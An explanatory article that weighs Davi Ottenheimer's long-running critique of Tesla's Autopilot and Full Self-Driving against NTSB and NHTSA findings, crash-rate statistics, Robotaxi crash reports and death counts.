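# Davi Ottenheimer's critique of Tesla's safety claims for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

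## Who is Davi Ottenheimer, and what was the original argument against Autopilot?

Davi Ottenheimer is a computer-security practitioner who has argued since 2016 that Tesla's driver-assistance systems are unsafe, and that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, mislead the public about what those systems can do. He argues this in conference talks and on his blog, flyingpenguin, which dates from 1995 and shares its name with his consultancy. According to the blog's biography, he has held senior security posts at Yahoo, the database company MongoDB and elsewhere, and has degrees in political science, philosophy and international history. According to *Davi Ottenheimer*, a profile by the security-research firm IANS, he has more recently worked on encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Neither biography lists any work in vehicle engineering, but his first argument about Tesla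 mostly did not require that background, since it concerned trust in machines and who is responsible for their decisions.

### The systems and the agencies

Tesla's basic system, Autopilot, has two main functions, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and brakes behind slower cars, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also steers through city streets. Tesla sells the version in customers' cars as "Supervised", and it needs an attentive driver. Both systems are Level 2 on the six-step scale of the engineering body SAE International, so the car steers and controls its speed while a human is responsible for watching the road. The NTSB's *Automated Vehicles* explains that designers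 of such systems assume the driver stays engaged the whole time.

Two US agencies with different powers investigate crashes involving these systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. The NTSB investigates crashes, determines a "probable cause" and makes recommendations. Under its own rules, it does not assign fault or blame. It cannot order a recall, and it has to ask for changes to regulations. NHTSA (2018) answered one set of these requests by letter. NHTSA can therefore end an inquiry without finding a defect while the NTSB lists the company's design among the causes of a death. This happened to Tesla in 2017, over the crash at the centre of Ottenheimer's argument.

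### The August 2016 keynote

Ottenheimer gave the talk on 3 August 2016 at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. It covered machine learning in general, meaning software that derives its rules from data, but a large part of the slides was about Tesla. The abstract in flyingpenguin's *2016 BSidesLV Ground Truth Keynote* (2016) mentioned "a Tesla autopilot that killed a man". *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (Ottenheimer, 2016) presents the argument in three steps.

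He began with trust, arguing that people readily believe machines will do things better than they do and that companies encourage this belief. One of his slides lists bad weather, unmarked lanes and school zones as conditions that a self-driving car can avoid and still seem to pass a test. Another quotes Tesla's claim at launch that Autopilot "relieves drivers of the most tedious and potentially dangerous aspects of road travel".

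Next he argued that machines repeat human mistakes, only faster. He cited ProPublica's finding that software for predicting reoffending falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. British researchers had reported that their program for labelling road scenes got more than 90 percent of pixels right, and Ottenheimer showed it failing badly on a road outside the United Kingdom. The failure illustrates why a score earned on one country's roads may be a poor guide to performance on another's, though a single image does not refute an average score.

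The last step of the argument concerned authority. Paul Wagenseil (2016), who covered the talk for the technology site Tom's Guide in *Self-Driving Cars Could 'Create Hell on Earth,' Researcher Says*, reported that Ottenheimer called the problem "authoritomation", the transfer of authority to automation. (The slides spell it "authorimation".) The transfer happens without anyone deciding who is now responsible. Ottenheimer illustrated this with a picture from May 2016 captioned "Caught Sleeping With Autopilot", and added that nobody had charged the driver with "Unauthorized Transfer of Responsibility". He wanted every algorithm to have an identifiable owner, an "algowner", whom others could hold to account.

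The first and third steps would hold even if the machine worked as its makers intended. A driver can trust a good lane-keeping system too much, and it may still be unsettled who is responsible for the result. Ottenheimer also made a narrower engineering point, that self-driving cars were still struggling on freeways. He ranked freeways as the easiest driving environment, followed by divided boulevards, residential streets, and urban streets.

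### The death of Joshua Brown

Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, had posted nearly two dozen clips of Autopilot on YouTube. In the last, from April 2016, a work truck drifts into his lane on a highway near Cleveland and the Tesla swerves right to avoid it. Brown credited the car, writing that he "actually wasn't watching that direction" and became aware of the danger when the warning chime sounded. Musk noticed the clip, which delighted Brown.

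Ottenheimer took the same clip as evidence of failure. The truck was in plain view, ahead and slightly to the left, and he counted 20 seconds before the car detected any risk. An attentive driver would have seen the truck begin to merge, realised he would soon be in its blind spot, and reacted. Brown had left that job to the car, so neither driver was aware of the other, which Wagenseil reported as a "double blind spot". The 20-second figure is Ottenheimer's own estimate from the video, but Brown conceded in his caption that he had not been paying attention. Ottenheimer had made the same criticism three weeks before Brown died, in a tweet of 17 April reproduced in the slides, where he wrote that a "human far earlier detects what Tesla blind to".

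On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Brown was driving east on US-27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on and the speed set to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed him.

Ottenheimer calculated on a slide that there had been roughly 11 seconds to stop. The truck driver remembered seeing the Tesla at the top of the hill, about 1,000 feet away, and a car travelling at 65 mph covers 95 feet a second. In a brake test, a Tesla had stopped from 60 mph in 108 feet. The NTSB later calculated up to 10.4 seconds, using a sight distance of 1,132 feet and the car's actual speed. Ottenheimer's distance was too short and his speed too low, but the two errors nearly cancelled out. The investigators agreed with him in substance, finding that either driver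 had enough time to prevent the crash.

His argument about what the car had sensed was weaker. Tesla had said that neither Autopilot nor Brown noticed the white trailer "against a brightly lit sky", and also that a sensor had picked up the truck but interpreted it as an overhead sign. The truck driver recalled that the Tesla had moved over at the last moment and headed for the middle of the trailer. Ottenheimer suggested instead that the software might have registered the space between the trailer's front and rear wheels as an open lane and steered for it.

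In November 2016 he gave a more technical talk at Kiwicon in Wellington, which flyingpenguin's *Kiwicon X* (2016) announced as a look at how "we can and will break things". Ottenheimer, in *Pwning Machine Learning (ML) for Fun and Profit*, went through the main kinds of machine learning and showed a way to defeat each. In one example an attacker alters a photograph of a bus so that the software labels it an ostrich. (He filed this under learning from unlabelled data. Image classifiers of that sort in fact learn from labelled pictures.)

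Ottenheimer's idea of a "false win" is central to his argument about Tesla. It means a result that looks like success only because nobody has yet shown it to be wrong. The usual safeguard is to train a model on part of the data and test it on the rest. In Ottenheimer's account, no such check preceded Brown's death. One slide reads "AutoPilot Thought It Was Winning", and so did the human, who "Imagined Tesla Better". He concluded that "ML Opacity + False Wins Led to Death". The near miss in April fits this explanation well, and the August slides had put Brown's reaction to Musk's attention under the heading "Brown Victory". This explanation is better than the one about the open lane because it does not depend on guessing what the sensors registered.

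### What the NTSB found

The NTSB adopted its final report in September 2017, and the car's recorded data count heavily against the open-lane theory. Investigators found no substantial change in steering angle at any point in the approach to the truck, so there was no late lane change for the theory to explain. Brown's last input was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact. The theory rested mainly on the memory of the truck driver, who declined to be interviewed by the board. Investigators also found no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot was not designed to recognise traffic crossing its path.

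The board's conclusion about trust was close to Ottenheimer's. It said the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's "operational design" had contributed to the overreliance by permitting Brown's "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and uses that Tesla's own guidance warned against.

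Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which it detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Brown responded enough to keep the system running, but at one point went nearly six minutes without detectable contact. The board concluded that force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The board could not establish why Brown was inattentive.

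The road also mattered. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this. US-27A has a wide median but also intersections and driveways, which seems to put it on the second rung of Ottenheimer's ladder, beyond the freeway. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Christopher Hart, a board member, added in a concurring statement that the name "Autopilot" might lead ordinary buyers to think they "need not pay any attention".

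Tesla had answers to some of these criticisms. In a statement that Ottenheimer put on a slide, the company said that Autopilot "does not allow the driver to abdicate responsibility". In September 2016 it shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel on many roads and temporarily disabled Autosteer for drivers who received three warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. None of the companies it contacted had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars of that period, and in track tests a Mercedes handled such cases no better than the Tesla. The failure to detect the trailer was therefore a limit of the whole industry, but Tesla was particularly open to criticism for what it let drivers do with a system that had that limit.

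The NTSB's statement of cause lists the truck driver first. Ottenheimer's 2016 slides quote the driver as a witness but assign him no blame.

### How the position hardened

According to Wagenseil's report, Ottenheimer held that Tesla bore "some responsibility" for the death, and that Brown was "just as culpable" for letting the car take over on the assumption that it would drive better than he did. Those phrases are Wagenseil's paraphrase, but the direct quotations support it: "Brown shifted the burden of safety to the car," Ottenheimer said, and "should have reacted much earlier". The slides place somewhat more of the blame on Tesla. One calls Brown the victim of "an Innovation Geared Precisely to People Like Him", and another blames aggressive marketing and secretive beta software for leaving "zero safety margin even for experts". Neither slide accuses Tesla of meaning to hurt anyone.

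In the 2024 flyingpenguin post *Tesla Owner Terrified of FSD After Multiple Homicide Attempts*, Ottenheimer wrote that in his August 2016 keynote he had "argued Tesla Autopilot was an algorithm engineered to kill, choosing to do harm". Neither the keynote slides nor Wagenseil's account contains that claim. He may have gone further aloud than in his slides, but a reporter would probably have reported such a claim. The words "choosing to do harm" do have a source from 2016. At Kiwicon, three months after the keynote, Ottenheimer wrote that Autopilot "Chose to kill human because 'overhead sign'". The "choice" he described was a misclassification, and later in the talk he listed errors by both the car and the driver.

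By 2021 the shared error had faded. In *Why Did The Driverless Car Cross The Road?*, Ottenheimer (2021) put Brown on a list of people killed by robots and drew Autopilot's safety logic as a decision tree. The tree branches on whether the system sees an object ahead, and both branches end in "Kill Human". Brown's crash is under "yes", with later crashes in which Teslas were supposedly "Trying to Navigate Under Trailers". This repeats the open-lane theory, four years after the NTSB had published data against it. The pattern of crashes was real. The NTSB investigated a very similar one at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, where a Tesla doing 69 mph went under a trailer. But a repeated failure to detect trailers would produce the same pattern, with no attempt to drive beneath them.

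The 2024 post also accuses Tesla of having "intentionally and rapidly deployed robots to kill". Ottenheimer cites an owner's complaint about FSD, Tesla's removal of radar from its cars and a court settlement. These might show recklessness or bad engineering, but they are not evidence that anyone designed the software to kill. The post also portrays drivers differently, as customers "falsely led to believe it would make them safe". Flyingpenguin has republished Wagenseil's article in full, so "just as culpable" and "engineered to kill" both appear on the blog as accounts of the same half-hour talk. The first account is much closer to the findings of the NTSB, which described an inattentive driver and a design that allowed the inattention to continue.

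## Do Tesla's crash statistics show that its systems are safer than human drivers?

A single crash such as Brown's cannot show whether a car is safer than average. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly statistics on how far its cars travelled between crashes, with Autopilot on and off, alongside a figure for all US traffic. In early 2021, it reported one crash about every 4.2 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with a national figure of one every 484,000 miles, which it attributed to NHTSA. This made Autopilot look almost nine times safer.

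Ottenheimer questioned the national figure in April 2021, in flyingpenguin's *True/False? "NHTSA reports an average of one accident per 484,000 miles"*. He doubted that NHTSA had ever published it, and argued that comparing it with Tesla's figures was unfair in any case. His argument about the comparison was mostly right, though he was mostly wrong about the source.

### The source of the 484,000 miles

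Tesla gave no link or date for the figure it attributed to NHTSA, and journalists were repeating it on Tesla's word. "Do you see the NHTSA reporting that anywhere? I do not," Ottenheimer wrote. The nearest thing to a source he could find was NHTSA's overview of crashes in 2019. He suggested that Tesla might be engaged in disinformation.

NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2021), which covers the same year, lists 6,756,000 police-reported crashes and 3,261,772 million miles of travel. That is one crash every 482,800 miles, within 0.3 percent of Tesla's figure. A total of 3.27 trillion miles would give one every 484,000 miles, so an earlier mileage estimate could explain the difference.

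Ottenheimer was correct in the narrow sense that the summary gives deaths and injuries per 100 million miles but not crashes per mile. Tesla should have shown its calculation. But anyone could work out the crash rate by dividing public figures, which Ottenheimer does not try in his post.

Tesla later gave a better reference for its benchmark. Its report for the end of 2022, which the blog Jabberwocking quotes, cited both NHTSA and the Federal Highway Administration. By then the benchmark had risen to one crash every 652,000 miles, while the same calculation gives about 465,000 to 497,000 miles for 2016 to 2019. Driving patterns may have changed during the pandemic, or Tesla may have changed what it counted.

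### Different cars, roads and crashes

Ottenheimer argued that the comparison was unfair because NHTSA's average covers every vehicle in all conditions, while Tesla's covers a small set of newer cars on easier roads. He called it "completely bogus" to compare Autopilot with "a 1995 rust-bucket on a dirt road". In Stanford CIS's *Tesla's Dubious Claims About Autopilot's Safety Record*, Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina describes comparisons between Autopilot and population-wide statistics as "ludicrous on their face". Tesla did not respond when asked why it compared such different kinds of driving.

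Some of Ottenheimer's supporting evidence was poor. On flyingpenguin, he compared 1,030,624 severe injuries in cars from 1995 to 2011 with 199,480 in cars from 2012 to 2018. Those are totals, not rates, and the first covers 17 model years while the second covers only seven.

He also wrote that Tesla did not define a crash, but Noah Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023) records its definition. Tesla counted a crash when "an airbag or other active restraint" deployed, which it said would happen in nearly any crash above about 12 mph. It also counted crashes in which Autopilot had switched off less than five seconds before impact. The problem is that NHTSA's total is not comparable, because it includes many police-recorded crashes in which no airbag deployed.

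Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, drew on a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of 3,500 ordinary drivers between 2012 and 2014. After weighting for age, those drivers had 668 crashes per 100 million miles that were serious enough to report to the police, but only 27 that set off an airbag. Tesla's Autopilot figure for early 2021 was 23.9, so most of the ninefold advantage disappears when it is compared with the rate for airbag crashes.

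That comparison is not reliable either. The figure of 27 is based on roughly nine crashes. Tesla also seems to count some crashes in which no airbag deployed, because its manually driven cars with active safety features (aids such as automatic emergency braking) had a rate of 48.8, nearly twice that of the ordinary drivers. Goodall concluded that the unclear definitions ruled out any direct comparison with the general public.

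He instead compared Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually with active safety features, using the company's reports from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the cars on Autopilot crashed 43 percent less often per mile. But drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30 percent of manually driven miles. The 3,500 ordinary drivers crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

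Goodall used that ratio, 2.01, to estimate how each group would have done on the ordinary drivers' mix of roads, which was 28 percent freeway. For the first quarter of 2021 the calculation runs as follows:

- If *f* is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, its overall rate of 23.9 equals 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f*, which makes *f* about 22.3.
- On the ordinary mix, the rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3, or about 38.6.

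The manual rate rises only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot does worse than manual driving.

The age of Tesla drivers also affects the company's crash rates. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1 percent were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers, and young drivers crash most often. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent. The adjustment barely changes the gap between Autopilot and manual driving, but it weakens any comparison with the public.

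Goodall's result depends on several assumptions. His road data came largely from around Boston in early 2018, and he had to treat every road with a speed limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. Autopilot's true advantage could easily be larger than the remaining 10 percent, or zero. The study supports Ottenheimer's charge that Tesla's comparison was misleading, but it does not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous.

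Ottenheimer also charted Tesla's figures and saw a "precipitous decline in safety". The crash rate with Autopilot on rose by 12 percent between early 2020 and early 2021, but it was still well below its level in early 2019. His description fits only manually driven Teslas without active safety features, whose rate rose from 64.1 to 102.2 crashes per 100 million miles.

In January 2023 Tesla revised all these figures, saying it had found duplicate crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall (2024) compared the two versions in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. Autopilot's rate for early 2021 fell slightly, to 21.6. The manual driving figures changed more. Tesla merged its two manual groups, whose rates had been 48.8 with active safety features and 102.2 without them, into one group with a rate of 101.6. That could be an average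 of the two earlier rates only if cars without the features accounted for about 99 percent of the manual miles, which is hard to believe because automatic emergency braking turns itself on at the start of every drive. Before the revision, Autopilot had crashed about half as often as manually driven cars with the features. Afterward, it seemed to crash about a fifth as often as all manually driven cars. Goodall suggested that some crashes might be missing from the data, but wanted more information from Tesla before drawing conclusions.

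### One injury in 100 million miles

On 14 April 2021 Musk made a much stronger claim, tweeting that Tesla was trying to get the "probability of no injury above 99.999999% of miles" in city driving, and that Autopilot was "already above that for highway driving". Ottenheimer quoted the tweet in flyingpenguin's *Tesla CEO Gaslighting Autopilot Safety Failures* (2021) and attacked it for muddling "production" and "beta" software, but he did not test the number.

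Musk was claiming less than one injury per 100 million highway miles, since a 99.999999 percent chance of getting through a mile without injury leaves a one in 100 million chance of injury. Tesla's latest quarterly figure was 23.9 Autopilot crashes over the same distance. An airbag can go off without anyone being hurt, and one crash can injure several people, but both figures could be right only if about 23 of every 24 such crashes hurt nobody.

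In NHTSA's data for 2019, 28 percent of police-reported crashes injured someone, even though many of the crashes were too minor to set off an airbag. At that share, Autopilot would have had nearly seven injury crashes per 100 million miles. Counting only freeway crashes makes little difference, since Goodall's method puts the freeway rate at about 22 crashes per 100 million miles. Tesla's reports gave no injury counts, so they cannot disprove Musk's claim, but they make it very unlikely.

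### Tesla's newer evidence for Full Self-Driving

Tesla has since moved its safety claims to FSD and now has better data. The most detailed data is in Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard supporting its application to offer FSD in Europe. Tesla froze the collision data in October 2025 for a months-long audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

The dashboard meets several of Ottenheimer's objections. It defines a "major" collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset, and it compares FSD with manually driven Teslas on the same class of road. These are its rates of major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025:

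| Road | FSD (Supervised) | Manual, with active safety features | Manual, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.643 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 1.390 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.483 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 2.058 |

FSD had 61 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and between 40 and 69 percent fewer depending on the class of road. If FSD's miles had been spread across the four classes of road in the same way as the manual miles, its overall rate would have been 48 percent lower. Far more of the advantage remains after this adjustment than after Goodall's. The FSD rates are based on 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, which is too many collisions for chance to explain the gap.

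The ratios in the last column are much larger. Tesla treats the cars in that column, mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles, as the best stand-in for the average car on the road. Even there, only the ratio for arterial roads comes close to ten to one, and its figure for manual driving is based on 23 collisions.

Tesla says it cannot control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, all of which could affect when people choose to use FSD. If a driver switches it off in snow or before confusing roadworks, some of the riskiest miles count as manual driving. Tesla therefore describes its results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Hardware may also affect the comparison, because the FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while its definition of the manual group includes no such limit.

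A human driver also supervises FSD, and Tesla credits the low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over. The dashboard is fairly good evidence that a driver supervising FSD crashes less than a person driving a Tesla alone, but it doesn't show how FSD would perform unsupervised.

The European test results add little to this. Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with no collisions caused by FSD, but manually driven Teslas in North America would average only about 0.4 major collisions over that distance.

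Tesla's executives have claimed much more than the dashboard supports. According to a letter of 16 June from Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". The senators, relying largely on a Reuters investigation published in May, asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's safety claims.

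Two of their criticisms closely resemble Ottenheimer's from 2021. Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with federal data on crashes that required towing, a broader category, even though federal airbag data existed. It had also compared its cars with the much older US fleet. The dashboard's comparison with other Teslas avoids both problems.

Another criticism, which also applies to the dashboard, concerns the time window Tesla uses to attribute crashes to FSD. Tesla counts a crash if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation, uses 30 seconds. Tesla says its window allows for the time a driver needs to spot a hazard and take control. Its published figures do not show how many crashes fall between the two limits. According to the letter, Tesla may also receive no data from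 some severe crashes.

NHTSA cannot determine from its own records whether Tesla's systems are safer than human drivers, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. The senators asked the agency to start collecting mileage data.

### Robotaxi crashes

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its crash count from Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Tesla's earnings data showed about 700,000 paid miles through November, and the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), projected this forward to about 800,000 by mid-January. Fourteen crashes over that estimated distance is one every 57,000 miles.

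News reports soon presented the estimate as a measurement. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, described the 800,000 miles as distance Tesla "has logged", and EVXL (2026), in *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*, said the numbers came directly from Tesla's federal filings. Ottenheimer had complained in 2021 that the press repeated a number without checking its source, and here the same practice worked against Tesla. If the cars also drove many miles without paying passengers, the true crash rate is lower.

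Fourteen crashes is a small sample. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The choice of benchmark matters even more. EVXL put the robotaxis' crash rate at about four times Tesla's figure for its average drivers (one minor collision per 229,000 miles) and nearly nine times a national figure of one crash per 500,000 miles.

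Both benchmarks leave out many small bumps, while the robotaxi count includes some. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists a car that hit an animal and another that crashed while reversing at 6 mph. Off the freeway, the ordinary drivers in Goodall's data had a crash of any kind every 31,000 miles and one serious enough to report to the police every 129,000. The robotaxi rate falls between the two, so whether the robotaxis did worse than human drivers depends on how serious the 14 crashes were. Tesla makes that hard to judge by redacting its descriptions of them as confidential business information. But every car had a monitor who could intervene, which should have reduced the number of crashes.

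Better benchmarks are possible. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at Tesla's competitor Waymo, calculated human crash rates separately for freeways and surface streets, using data from four states including Texas. *More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argues that robotaxis should be compared with professional taxi drivers, but the evidence on taxi drivers is uncertain. A July 2026 New York report found them far safer than average, but its safety analysis was withdrawn within days because of discrepancies in the city's data.

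The crash count has since grown. Electrek's *Tesla reports another 'Robotaxi' crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) reported 15 crashes and noted that without new mileage figures, nobody could tell whether the service was getting safer. The vendor blog BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record* (2026) lists 17 through March 2026 and says Tesla's system was at least partly at fault in six.

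On Tesla's summer earnings call, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents". As DSHR's Blog points out, Tesla decides what counts as notable. Even if the claim means the robotaxis had no police-reported crashes, a driver with the average US crash rate for 2019 would have a roughly 45 percent chance of driving that far without one.

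## How many deaths has Ottenheimer counted, and what have federal investigators found?

Ottenheimer also supports his critique with death counts, most of which he takes from a volunteer dataset called Tesla Deaths, the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and local news. In April 2024 he put the number of deaths linked to Autopilot at 44. That month NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot after identifying 14 deaths in crashes where drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a role. The two figures measure different things, but Ottenheimer tends to treat such gaps as signs of a cover-up.

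### Where the totals come from

*Tesla Deaths* (2022), which volunteers compile, records any crash involving a Tesla in which a driver, passenger, cyclist, motorcyclist or pedestrian died, regardless of who was at fault. It separately counts deaths in crashes where Autopilot was confirmed, or only claimed, to be on. The total for all crashes is many times the Autopilot total. In 2023 Ottenheimer wrote of 41 driver-assistance deaths "out of many hundreds killed by Tesla".

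*Tesla Deaths* (2024), a later version, lists its affiliation as TSLAQ, a loose network of Tesla critics, many of them investors betting that the share price will fall. They have a motive to look hard for cases, though anyone can check the entries against news reports. The bigger weakness is that the count includes "claimed" cases, which may not have been verified. A *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes* held by Oregon's legislature gives 65 reported deaths up to October 2025, of which 54 were verified. Early accounts can also omit important facts. Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that investigators established in July 2026 that a driver had overridden FSD before a death.

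In flyingpenguin's *NHTSA ADAS SGO and TeslaDeaths.com Compared*, Ottenheimer tried to explain why Tesla Deaths listed 41 driver-assistance deaths, more than NHTSA's data did. He sorted the agency's public file by severity and found 26 fatal crashes reported by Tesla, with 30 deaths. The other 11 people had died between January 2016 and May 2020, three of them in Norway, Japan and China. He blamed political interference at NHTSA, but the limits of the agency's reporting order are enough to explain all 11 omissions. As he conceded near the end, the order dates only from 2021 and covers only the United States.

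He also noted that Tesla accounted for about 80 percent of the reported crashes and all but one of the fatal ones. A report means only that the system was on shortly before the crash. Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022) had warned that NHTSA's data did not show whether the technology or the driver was to blame. Tesla also learns of many crashes automatically through telemetry (data its cars send back), while most competitors wait for customers to file claims. NHTSA concluded that this did not fully explain Tesla's large share of the reports.

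### The 29 and the 44

In flyingpenguin's *NHTSA Increases Official Report to 29 (out of 44) Deaths*, from April 2024, Ottenheimer wrote that there had "officially" been "29 avoidable deaths", and set this against the 44 in Tesla Deaths. The 29 comes from a table in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), where it is the number of fatal crashes. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It sorted them like this:

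| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver overrode Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
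| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

Fifteen of the 29 fatal crashes are in groups that NHTSA excluded from its analysis, including four where the other vehicle was at fault. NHTSA connected 14 deaths with the misuse of Autopilot, so 29 is about twice the correct count of those deaths. But 29 is too low a count of everyone who died in the 956 crashes. The first 446 crashes killed 18 people, and the remaining 510 include another 14 fatal crashes, so at least 32 people died.

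The mistake may not have started with Ottenheimer, because much of his post repeats a news report, which is preserved in Tesla Club Sweden's *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*. But he also mentions in the post that another vehicle hit the Tesla in some of the crashes, so he should not have called all 29 deaths avoidable.

Ottenheimer called the gap between 29 and 44 "a huge delta" from what Tesla was reporting to NHTSA. Part of the gap comes from comparing 29 crashes with 44 deaths. Four of the deaths he had listed in 2023 were also outside the scope of NHTSA's review, because they happened abroad or before 2018. NHTSA also used owners' complaints, media reports and data from the cars, so the 29 was not Tesla's number. The rest of the gap could include Autopilot deaths that NHTSA missed, but confirming that would require matching the two lists case by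 case.

Ottenheimer was more accurate about the 211 frontal crashes, for which he correctly gave 14 deaths. He also repeated NHTSA's figure of 49 injuries, which in the agency's table covers only the first 143 of those crashes. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the 211 crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten in 19 of those. Ottenheimer's statement that drivers had "more than enough time" is therefore fair for over half of these 109 crashes, though in eight the hazard was visible for less than two seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could examine braking, the driver either never braked or braked only in the last second.

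One of the fatal crashes closely resembled Joshua Brown's. In July 2023, a Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time, which Ottenheimer had also argued about Brown's crash in 2016.

His quotation about Tesla's design is also accurate. NHTSA called the company "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on driver engagement with a system that put few limits on its use. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. NHTSA compared Tesla with its competitors, although Ottenheimer said it had measured the deficiencies against "industry safety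 standards". He also attributed them to "Tesla management", but NHTSA did not discuss who in the company had made the decisions.

Ottenheimer made the central point years before NHTSA did. The agency ended its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The NTSB had reached a similar view of Brown's crash by September 2017. Neither agency found that Tesla intended the misuse, but Ottenheimer calls the design "intentionally terrible".

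### Does Tesla hide 80 percent of its crashes?

The most serious charge in the April 2024 post is that "over 80%" of crashes "allegedly are being hidden from authorities by design". Ottenheimer based this on the news report's statement that Tesla collects data on around 18 percent of crashes reported to police. He added the words "due to management choices" in brackets.

For the most part, Tesla receives crash data only when an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a similar device fires. To show how many crashes this could leave out, NHTSA looked at federal crash data for 2021 and found that airbags had deployed in 18 percent of police-reported crashes nationwide. That figure covers all makes of car, and nobody measured the share for Teslas.

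The other 82 percent are crashes in which no airbag deployed, which Tesla notes are usually less serious. Tesla's automatic data therefore miss many minor crashes, partly because of how the company set up its telemetry. The percentage cannot be evidence of concealment from the authorities, because the police already know about every crash in NHTSA's calculation.

More worryingly, NHTSA also found that Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash if the car has no cellular signal or the crash destroys its antenna. The agency identified crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla had never received telemetry about.

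There is better evidence that Tesla reports crashes late and keeps the details from the public. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). In one case, Tesla took until 27 June 2024 to report a fatal FSD crash of 28 November 2023. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla also redacts the crash description in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

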